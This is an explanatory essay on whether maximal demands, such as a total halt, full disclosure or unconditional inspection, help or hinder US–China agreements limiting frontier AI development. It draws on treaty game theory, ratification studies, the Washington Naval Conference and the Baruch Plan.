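# How maximal demands affect the prospects of international agreements on AI development

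## What counts as a maximal demand in an agreement on AI?

International agreements on AI development are commitments between governments about how companies and states may build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most work on these systems happens in the United States and China. Many of the agreements exist only as proposals, which vary widely in how much they would require of governments. The mildest would have governments tell one another about accidents. The most ambitious would have them stop all frontier AI development, reveal every AI project they run, or open any building to foreign inspectors on request. Requirements like these, at the far end of what anyone could ask, are maximal demands.

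### How developers build frontier AI

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model text, compare its output with what should have come next, and adjust the numbers slightly. Developers measure the total computation in arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would have needed more than six centuries to train GPT-4.

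Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and the number keeps rising. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation has come from adding chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from better chips. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The data centers that house these chips have become huge. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and hold more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4.

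After the big initial training run, which no longer takes most of the effort, developers do post-training, in which the model practises particular skills such as writing software. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computation in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. On that estimate, an agreement that counted only the initial run would by then miss more than half of the two companies' computation.

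Research staff find methods that get the same ability out of less computation. They are few and unevenly spread. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Inspectors will have a much harder time tracking new methods than counting chips.

### The US–China gap

Governments want AI for economic productivity, military leadership and global influence, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Debate in Washington tends to focus on the size of the American lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

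The most careful official measurement of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It estimated each model's ability from the test questions the model answered correctly, then checked when American models had reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind. The result calls for some caution because CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Epoch AI independently found a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

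Other reports give the gap as a small percentage, but its size depends heavily on the test. Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and The Straits Times reports 3%, from a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model and the best American one both scored 96% on a mathematics contest, but on a private software test DeepSeek's scored 44% and the American one 78%. In November 2026, less than two months after the 3% figure, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the leading American model at 65 points and the leading Chinese one at 47 on a different index. Months of lag are a more useful measure when considering an agreement, because countries gain or lose time under one.

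Seven or eight months seems a fair estimate of the lag, though it may be low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies keep their best models longer before releasing them. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips.

Analysts disagree about what would happen to the American lead if the United States slowed down alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a Chinese company might catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That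 advantage should produce a 13-month lead, but Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have less to copy. On that view, the United States could regulate without China's agreement, and a proposal designed to win Beijing over is somewhat less urgent. But the evidence on how much distillation helps is thin, and a government that relied on this estimate to justify a pause would risk losing its lead.

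### Scope, depth and participation

People often call a proposed agreement "ambitious" without saying in which respect. There are three to keep apart.

Scope is the set of activities, systems and actors that an agreement covers. If the United States and China capped the size of training runs, they could apply the cap only to private companies or extend it to military laboratories. Extending it would widen the scope without changing the size of the cap or which countries sign.

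Depth is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A cap of 10³⁰ operations on training runs would have no depth today, since no developer has the chips for such a run. A cap of 10²⁴ on the same activity would be very deep, because DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times that much. Depth can also differ between parties to the same agreement. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A cap set between what the two sites can manage would restrict an American company a great deal and a Chinese one very little.

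Participation is which states join, and whether they include those whose conduct the agreement is meant to change. If forty governments with no frontier developers signed the 10²⁴ cap, no training run would stop. Scher and colleagues think that even the United States and China together would not be enough for long, because without enforcement elsewhere they expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably within a couple of years.

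Wide scope does not imply depth either. A pledge by every government to develop all AI "responsibly" covers everything and changes nothing.

### Halt, disclosure, access

A total halt is a ban on advancing AI capabilities beyond a set point, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. On the first day, a government would have to order every developer on its territory, private or military, to shut down training runs past that point and start no new ones. In the United States, this means telling some of the country's most valuable companies to stop their main line of work, under whatever legal authority Congress had given the president. The orders would also cover researchers, because better methods raise capability too. Existing models could stay in use, as Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) envisage in their draft treaty for a halt.

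Full disclosure means declaring all AI projects and their contents. It would start with an inventory of every large group of chips, covering where it is, who owns it, what is running on it, with which code and data, and what the resulting models can do. The inventory would include the intelligence services' projects. Disclosure may be harder to grant than a halt, even though nobody has to stop working, because a government can lift a halt if the deal collapses but cannot take back what it has told a rival.

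Unconditional access means that inspectors may enter any site at any time and see anything there, and the host may not refuse. A government would have to give company laboratories, weapons institutes and military bases standing orders to admit foreign inspectors without notice. Negotiators usually contrast this with managed access, in which the two sides agree on procedures that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

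A proposal can contain one or several of these demands, and a maximal demand of one kind often comes with moderate terms of another. The MIRI draft's limits on training, for example, are about as severe as any proposed, but inspectors would see a developer's data only under supervision, in logged sessions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft's governing council, at first just the United States and China, would approve short-notice inspections and act by unanimity. On a plain reading, either government could block an inspection of its own sites.

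### A ladder of demands

Several possible demands fall short of a halt. The table lists five demands in rough order of how much a government would give up.

| Demand | What a government gives up | What the others must check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The option of keeping quiet about serious accidents with its AI systems | Whether an incident they learn of by other means went unreported |
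| Shared testing practice | The freedom to judge its models by its own tests alone, and some knowledge of their weaknesses | Whether developers ran the agreed tests, and on the model they actually use |
| Limits on particular uses | Named uses, such as AI-run cyberattacks on power grids | Who carried out an attack, and whether AI had a part in it |
| Compute cap | Training runs above an agreed number of operations, and any lead that larger runs would bring | Where the chips are and what they are computing |
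| Halt | Further advances in capability by any route | Everything under a compute cap, plus what researchers are working on |

The entries in the right-hand column don't get steadily harder on the way down. A limit on uses requires governments to give up less than a compute cap does, but it is probably harder to check, because software leaves few outward traces, while a training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. MIRI gives this as its reason for controlling hardware first. It also explains why governments can promise restraint in use so early, since a promise that nobody can check is easy to make. MIRI's suggested path to a halt begins with a joint commitment by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs come next, and binding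 limits on training come later.

The step from a compute cap to a halt is larger than it looks, and proposals sometimes blur the two. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the compute developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. Suppose better methods halve, every year, the computation that a given level of ability requires (the rate is invented for illustration). Under a cap of C operations, developers could after t years build what would have taken C × 2ᵗ operations at the start. After three years, that is eight times the cap, reached without breaking the rule. To turn a cap into a halt, the parties must either keep lowering it or restrict research itself. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research, which extends verification beyond data centres to what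 scientists study and publish.

Disclosure and access are not a separate rung because they can accompany any of the five. Two governments could agree on a generous compute cap and still demand unrestricted access to each other's laboratories to enforce it. A modest limit with maximal inspection might then be harder to sign than a strict limit that governments could verify with satellites and chip sales records.

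### Why the evidence is indirect

No agreement limiting frontier AI development exists. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it doesn't require anyone to limit the size of the models they train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. To study how such an agreement might end, Finke assumes one between the NATO members and China, then reasons from older treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer.

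No direct evidence shows whether a very large demand scares governments away from an AI agreement or draws them in. Both claims rely on treaty records, bargaining experiments, the history of arms talks, and what officials have said and signed about AI so far. Finke's comparison gives one reason to use this evidence carefully. AI resembles nuclear and biological weapons in the size of the danger, but it resembles environmental regulation in the income that states would forgo by accepting limits. A government considering a halt to AI would have to worry both about losing economic growth and about a rival gaining a military advantage by cheating. Governments that gave up biological weapons did not have the first worry, and those that agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals did not have the second.

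## Do treaties that ask for more attract fewer members?

A state joins an agreement if it expects to gain more by joining than it gives up. This is the participation condition, and it is harder to meet for a treaty than for a national law. A province has to obey a national law it opposed, but a government can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes.

A stricter limit on frontier AI should remove more danger, but it also requires states to give up more economic growth and military advantage. It will attract a particular state if that state values the added safety more than the additional growth and advantage it would lose, and drive it away if not. Governments will judge this differently because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

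### Two states and one demand

Take two states, A and B. The numbers here are purely illustrative, and the example assumes that both states keep whatever they sign.

Let d be the size of the demand, from 0 (no limits) to 1 (a full halt). Let r be a state's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if nobody limits AI, and suppose that an agreement of size d removes the fraction d of that risk. If avoiding an otherwise certain catastrophe is worth 100 units, the state's expected gain is 100 × r × d. Its loss from the restrictions is 15 × d². Because d is squared, each further restriction of the same size adds a larger loss than the one before, as would happen if governments gave up their least valuable projects first. Going from no limits to d = 0.1 loses the state 0.15 units, while going from 0.9 to a full halt loses it 2.85.

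State A believes the risk is 20%. A full halt gives it a gain of 20 and a loss of 15, a surplus of 5, so it signs. State B believes the risk is 5%. It would lose the same 15 but gain only 5, so it refuses. If d is the size of the demand and d = 1 is a full halt, B's surplus is 5d − 15d². B will accept any demand up to d = 1/3, where its surplus reaches zero, and none beyond that.

| Demand (d) | A's surplus | B's surplus | Combined |
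|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.92 | 0.42 | 3.33 |
| 1/3 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/2 | 6.25 | −1.25 | 5.00 |
| 5/6 | 6.25 | −6.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | −10.00 | −5.00 |

If B refuses, A may still be able to bring it in with a side payment, such as money, trade concessions or access to technology. At d = 1/2, B loses 1.25 and A gains 6.25, so a side payment worth 2 would leave both better off than with no deal. At a full halt, B loses 10 and A gains only 5, so no payment that A would be willing to make can bring B in. The same is true whenever d is above 5/6. Below that, a deal is still possible, but a large demand raises the payment B needs.

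Even A, which would sign a full halt, would do slightly better under a weaker treaty. Its surplus peaks at 6.67 when d = 2/3, because A would lose more by going from there to a full halt than it would gain from the reduced risk.

The example also shows roughly how much persuasion could achieve. A state accepts demands up to d = 6.67 × r, so persuading B that the risk is 10% rather than 5% would double the largest demand it accepts without payment.

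### If only a full halt works

We can replace the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the demand with the assumption that only a full halt reduces it at all. This is roughly the view of someone who thinks any continued progress ends in a superintelligence nobody can control, and that slower progress only delays this.

At d = 1/2 each state now loses 3.75 and gains nothing, so A should refuse the compromise as firmly as B does. Both should also refuse every other demand short of a halt, including the modest ones that B was willing to sign earlier. This is the strongest argument for demanding a halt. If it is right, a negotiator who weakens the demand to get B's signature ends up with an agreement that achieves nothing and leaves both states worse off.

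But B's surplus at d = 1 is still −10, so it is no more willing to accept a halt than before. It joins only if it believes the risk is at least 15%, or somewhat more than 10% if A gives B nearly all of its own surplus. Being right about what would work doesn't help the advocates of a halt get one, except by giving them a good reason to focus on changing B's mind about the risk.

The truth is probably between the two versions. A fixed compute cap, for instance, constrains developers less as they find better methods, so a partial measure might help a lot for three years and very little after ten. But a state that wants three years to work on safety would still give something up to get them.

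### Thresholds in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) set out a version of the all-or-nothing case and tested it on people playing for money. Economists usually treat climate talks as a prisoners' dilemma, in which all countries would be better off if they all cut emissions, but each does better by not cutting, whatever the others do. A catastrophic threshold can turn this into a coordination game. If everyone knows that total cuts below a certain amount will bring disaster, each country wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs.

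In experiments of this kind, each player has a fund and decides how much of it to spend on imaginary emission cuts. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, every player suffers a large loss. Barrett and Dannenberg found that when players knew where the threshold was, collective action to avoid this loss was "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay.

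A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why. Two players will each lose 30 if their combined contributions fall short of a threshold. If both know the threshold is 20 and each has promised 10, a player who holds back 1 saves 1 but loses 30, so both contribute in full. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40. Each extra unit contributed lowers the chance of disaster by one in 40, which is worth 0.75 to each player. Together they would gain 1.5 for every 1 contributed, but the contributor gives up 1 to gain 0.75, so neither contributes.

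If the range narrows to between 10 and 30, the extra unit is worth 1.5 to whoever pays for it, and a promise of 15 each can hold again. The theory predicts that behaviour will change sharply around a certain level of uncertainty, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that it did in a follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic, or whether there is a single such level. So AI looks more like the version of the game in which cooperation collapsed. Halting at today's level would keep AI below every plausible threshold, just as two players who contribute 20 each cover the whole range up to 40. But each player would be tempted to contribute slightly less, since any one unit is unlikely to determine whether they reach the threshold. AI developers could use the same argument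 to justify one more modest training run.

Talk of a threshold may still be useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that players facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than players facing none, though often too little to avoid the disaster.

The experiments also don't test B's main objection, because the players accepted the experimenters' word that a disaster was possible and would hit everyone. A government that does not believe in the disaster is a much bigger obstacle than uncertainty about how bad it would be. The laboratory result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone proposing a halt until governments agree that the danger exists and roughly where it begins.

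### Agreements that nobody can enforce

So far both states have kept their promises, but no world government exists to make them do so. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what agreements can achieve without such enforcement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Suppose ten countries share a lake. Cleaning up costs a country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. (This is a simplified example with made-up numbers, not one of Barrett's models.) If all ten clean up, each gets 20 at a cost of 5. But a country that quits while the other nine continue gets 18 at no cost, so it quits. Others quit for the same reason until three are left. Each of the three gets 6 at a cost of 5. If one of them left, the other two would each bear a cost of 5 for a benefit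 of 4, so they would quit too, and the country that left first would lose its net gain of 1. The seven countries that don't clean up each get 6 at no cost.

Barrett's own two models are richer. One determines membership, terms and the behaviour of outsiders together, and the other treats the agreement as a game that countries repeat indefinitely. In both models, such agreements can achieve little more than having no agreement would when many countries share the resource.

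That gloomy result depends on there being many countries. Suppose there are only two, and each country's cleanup costs it 3 and is worth 2 to each of them. If both clean up, both gain 1. If either walks out, the other stops too, and both are back at zero. Cooperation is only worthwhile if both take part, so neither can free-ride on the other. The United States and China are in something like this position on a halt, because neither would be likely to keep one for long while the other raced ahead. Open free-riding is a smaller problem between two powers than among 190 countries, but secret cheating remains a large one.

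Cheating matters more as the demand grows. State A from the earlier example believes in a 20% risk. If we assume that A loses the whole benefit of the agreement when B cheats but still bears the cost, A will sign a full halt only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to keep it, because the benefit is 20 and the cost is 15. At d = 1/2 the benefit is 10 and the cost 3.75, so A needs only 37.5% confidence. Governments that are worried about the risk but don't trust each other much might therefore accept half the demand and refuse the whole.

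*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance may reflect which treaties states choose to sign. It was responding to scholars who saw that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any punishment for violations, and concluded that punishment was unnecessary. The paper compares the states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. A treaty is easy to keep if it asks states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance with such a treaty doesn't show how a demanding one would fare.

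In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them by the same amount. A country that cheats gains for a while, and then the other punishes it by suspending the agreement for some time. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain, even one that never ends, is 37.19%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the important result is that beyond some depth, even the threat of permanent retaliation isn't enough to prevent cheating.

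They reviewed American arms agreements since 1945 and found most of them shallow. The SALT II treaty of 1979 cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but, by their account, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. They doubted how much credit the deeper agreements deserved for arms cuts, because those agreements came at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was disappearing. In trade, they found that deeper agreements came with stronger enforcement. Under the old rules, a country accused of breaking its commitments could veto the ruling against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, created in the 1990s with deeper commitments, removed the veto.

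A maximal demand for AI needs an equivalent of that stronger enforcement. The obvious punishment for breaking a halt is for the other side to resume development. That deters only if the other side learns of the breach early enough to catch up and is willing to restart the race it signed the treaty to end.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thought the limits in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, were too generous. But he thought tightening them would achieve little unless a new treaty could make countries both join and comply. Trade restrictions might be strong enough to do this, but governments might not believe the threat of them or accept it as legitimate. He preferred separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

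### Different obligations for different members

If a reluctant state will sign only a weak agreement, the willing states can leave it out and agree on a strong one. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility but answered "We do not know" to the question of whether states have to choose between a deep agreement and a broad one.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off comes mostly from assuming that every member must accept the same policy. If eleven states, ranked from least to most by how much pollution they want to allow, choose one common limit by majority vote, they will settle on the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the first five vote, they will settle on the limit the third prefers, which is stricter. Adding reluctant states therefore loosens the common limit for every member.

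Real treaties often set different terms for different members. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set individual emissions targets for the countries that had them. Gilligan sees no reason why letting in a heavy polluter on easy terms should make the others pollute more. The heavy polluter wants to keep its own emissions high, but it gains nothing from the others' emissions.

He works through a case with five states. Four would like to pollute at a level of 1 and the fifth at 2, and each would like the others not to pollute at all. Without a treaty, the total is 6. One state proposes terms, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. If all five join, the fifth state cuts its pollution only to 1.34, the proposer cuts to 0.51 and the other three cut to 0.11 each, for a total of 2.18. If the other four leave the fifth out, it stays at 2, they cut less than they would in the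 five-state treaty, and the total is 3.47. Letting in the reluctant state on lenient terms makes the treaty both broader and deeper, because the others make larger cuts in return for its partial one.

A total halt takes this flexibility away, because every member has to go to zero. Gilligan doesn't calculate that case, but his formula can be applied to it. A state's loss is the square of the distance between its own pollution and its preferred level, plus the squares of everyone else's pollution. With no treaty, the fifth state loses 4, one for each of its neighbours. If all five go to zero, it still loses 4, the square of its preferred level of 2. It would have no reason to sign, even though each of the others' losses would fall from 7 to 1.

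The weak point of Gilligan's model, as he acknowledges, is the rule that every state must accept the treaty. In his example, the fifth state would do better outside, polluting freely while the other four cut their pollution. It signs only because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty. That is unrealistic in most environmental talks, since treaties usually enter into force when enough states have ratified them. Between two AI powers it is nearly true, because an agreement needs both of them. The model therefore suits a bilateral deal on AI better than the global treaties Gilligan had in mind.

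Two states can also tailor terms more easily than a large group can. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement for all states wastes incentives. It makes the same offer to states with very different costs of compliance, so some get more than they need to join. Separate bilateral deals avoid this but take more work to negotiate. Two states have only one deal to negotiate, though later members might want their own terms.

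### What states have ratified

The largest direct test is *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013). They collected 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country, and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. The counts ranged from 1 to 180. They recorded from the text of each treaty whether it had certain features, then estimated how each feature changed the number of ratifications, controlling for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

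| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Treaties with numerical targets had fewer members, as the trade-off predicts. By the same study's count, 170 countries had ratified the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no numerical targets, and 109 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which did. However, inspections and penalties did not seem to deter countries from joining. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get members.

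Their finding on monitoring probably doesn't carry over to AI, though it would be very good news if it did. As they acknowledge, the provisions in environmental treaties may be too weak to deter governments from joining. They recorded only whether a treaty had a monitoring clause, so a yearly report to a secretariat counts the same as an on-site inspection. A government that is willing to report its emissions may still object to foreign inspectors in its military data centres.

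The 30% figure shows that precise promises reduce membership, but it is only weak evidence that demanding ones do, because a numerical target can be specific without demanding much. A cap of 10³⁰ operations on training runs, for example, would be precise but would demand little today. Treaties that established their own secretariat also attracted 34% fewer ratifications than treaties without one, and Bernauer and colleagues suggest that the treaties with secretariats may simply have been more ambitious.

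The sample leaves out proposals whose demands were so large that the talks collapsed. These are the proposals that deterred states most, so their absence probably makes large demands look less off-putting than they are. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that some of the hardest issues may never reach the negotiating table.

The large effect of assistance fits the worked example, where a side payment makes possible a deal that would otherwise fail. A treaty with numerical targets and aid for developing countries would be expected to get about five times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither (0.70 × 7.48 = 5.2). Most countries are developing countries, so offering them aid attracts many members. The same offer would do little to persuade the two states with the largest AI industries to join.

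Evidence from trade suggests timing might matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth appears when a group of states makes its first agreement, because a large group wants too many different things, and that it should disappear in follow-up agreements. By that argument, a first treaty limiting AI would face the trade-off.

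*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* supports starting with shallow commitments. In its model, every country does better under broad, shallow, short-lived agreements than under narrow, deep, lasting ones, and membership can grow over time from a small beginning. That result fits a problem like climate change, where each contribution adds a little to a shared total. Partial contributions would be worth much less for AI if a single secret project could undo everyone else's restraint.

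### What voters will support

Governments that depend on voters also need support at home to join a treaty. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They showed respondents hypothetical climate agreements and randomly varied the features to isolate the effect of each one.

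Higher costs reduced support in all four countries. Support rose when agreements shared costs in ways people thought fair, included more countries, and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. In the United States, switching to more popular design features was enough to raise support from 29% to 47%, though that is still short of a majority.

People seem to dislike paying more and to like knowing that others will pay too. A maximal demand on AI, such as a halt, would be expensive but would also bind rivals. It is hard to guess which would matter more to American voters from a survey about carbon emissions, where the costs arrive as household bills. Surveys in four Western democracies are also weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

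### When the members are rivals

Environmental treaties address harm that countries cause one another unintentionally. The United States and China are also competing with each other, which changes the participation condition in several ways.

The most obvious of these is what a state gives up by joining. In the worked example, A and B each gave up 15 under a full halt. A state that leads in AI also gives up its lead, or at least the chance to make it permanent. Suppose this raises A's loss to 25 × d². A still believes in a 20% risk, but a full halt now leaves it 5 worse off, and it will accept nothing above d = 0.8. A government can be seriously worried about catastrophe and still refuse to stop because it expects to win. The outside option, meaning what a state expects to get if it stays out, is therefore better for whichever side thinks it is ahead. It gets worse for both sides if they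 come to see the race itself as the danger.

Side payments are also harder to make in an AI agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay poor ones to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and this money doesn't endanger the countries that pay it, but selling advanced chips to a military rival might endanger the seller. In the worked example at d = 1/2, A could give up as much as five times what the concession was worth to B before the deal stopped being worthwhile for A. That margin shrinks as the demand grows. At d = 2/3, B needs 3.33 and A has 6.67 to give, so the ratio falls to two.

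Rivalry helps an agreement in one way, by keeping the number of members small. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, observes that a pause between the two leading AI powers would have few players and a large shared stake, and finds in a model that cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains. But if either of the two refuses, there is no agreement, whereas a climate treaty that loses 30% of its potential members still has the other 70%.

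## What happened when earlier arms and environmental talks began with total demands?

Theory allows for either result, and both have occurred when governments asked their rivals for everything. In 1921 the United States proposed an end to battleship building and got most of what it asked for within three months. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but no agreement followed. In 1981 it proposed scrapping a whole class of missiles, which some of its own officials thought hopeless, and it secured an agreement to do so six years later.

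### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States and Japan went on building the large fleets they had begun during it, and Britain felt it had to keep up. The United States invited the other naval powers to Washington, and on the opening day Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that nobody build a capital ship (a battleship or battle cruiser) for ten years and that the three main navies scrap the ones they were building. In his speech, which appears in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that the only way out of the race was "to end it now", because one country's building programme leads to another's and nobody could regulate the race while it continued.

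Hughes began by offering to scrap American ships, thirty of them, totaling almost 850,000 tons, according to American Heritage. Nearly three-quarters of that tonnage was still under construction, and the United States had already spent over $330 million on it. Britain would scrap about 583,000 tons, mostly older ships, and Japan about 449,000. The United States would therefore account for roughly 45% of the tonnage scrapped.

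Hughes wanted to fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, this was hardest in terms of relative strength on Japan, whose navy had calculated that it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific.

Japan countered with 70%. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, eventually overruled his officers and accepted 60%. In return, the powers agreed to build no new fortifications on their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the United States to fight near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's scrap list, and the Americans and British each got two extra modern ships to make up for it.

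The powers signed a treaty in February 1922. EBSCO gives the final caps on capital ships as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Hughes got most of the cuts to capital ships that he asked for. He had also asked for limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty left those out, and a race to build cruisers followed. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it was leaving. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the treaty a truce.

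Several factors besides the boldness of his offer may explain Hughes's success. The British prime minister, Lloyd George, was desperate to save money and, according to The National Interest, told his new navy minister to cut spending even if that meant telling the admirals to go to hell. The American sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looked. According to a US Navy history, voters had rejected President Wilson's agenda, including a further expansion of the fleet, in the 1920 election, so Congress might never have paid to finish the ships Hughes offered to give up. American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese delegation's messages, and the NSA credits them with helping the negotiators get Japan down to its minimum position.

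The codebreaking could explain why Japan settled for 60%, but the three governments agreed to stop building to save money. Britain in particular could expect to come third if the race went on, so its alternative to a deal was poor, and it was relieved to receive a very large demand.

The limits were also easy to check. Hughes asked governments to tell each other when they laid down or scrapped a ship. He didn't ask for inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft, on the grounds that anyone could adapt commercial ones.

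### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which the US delegate presented to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, and its staff would have free access to every country. Baruch argued that this control would make inspection easier, because if nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the discovery of any such plant outside the authority's control would be an unambiguous warning.

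He also demanded swift punishment for violators, with no veto. He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The demand for punishment was his own addition. OSTI notes that the American report on which he based the plan deliberately omitted enforcement, to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union.

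The two countries would have had to make their concessions at different times. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, hand over control of its uranium and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only once the control system was working. The United States was still offering a real concession, though its advantage would not last. Two senior American science officials had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

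Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), replied with a total demand of his own in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which called for a ban first. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that countries would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, and that the veto would stay "in any circumstances". Like the American plan, this asked the other side to go first, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

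The Soviet position moved a little, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's archive showing that a Soviet scientific adviser thought his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

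The UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless. In 1947 the Soviet Union made a more detailed proposal. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), considered it very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That proposal also failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

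People who write about AI draw different lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants the United States and China to lead a bold treaty on the same model and succeed where Baruch failed. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty in its *Cold War to Code War*. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

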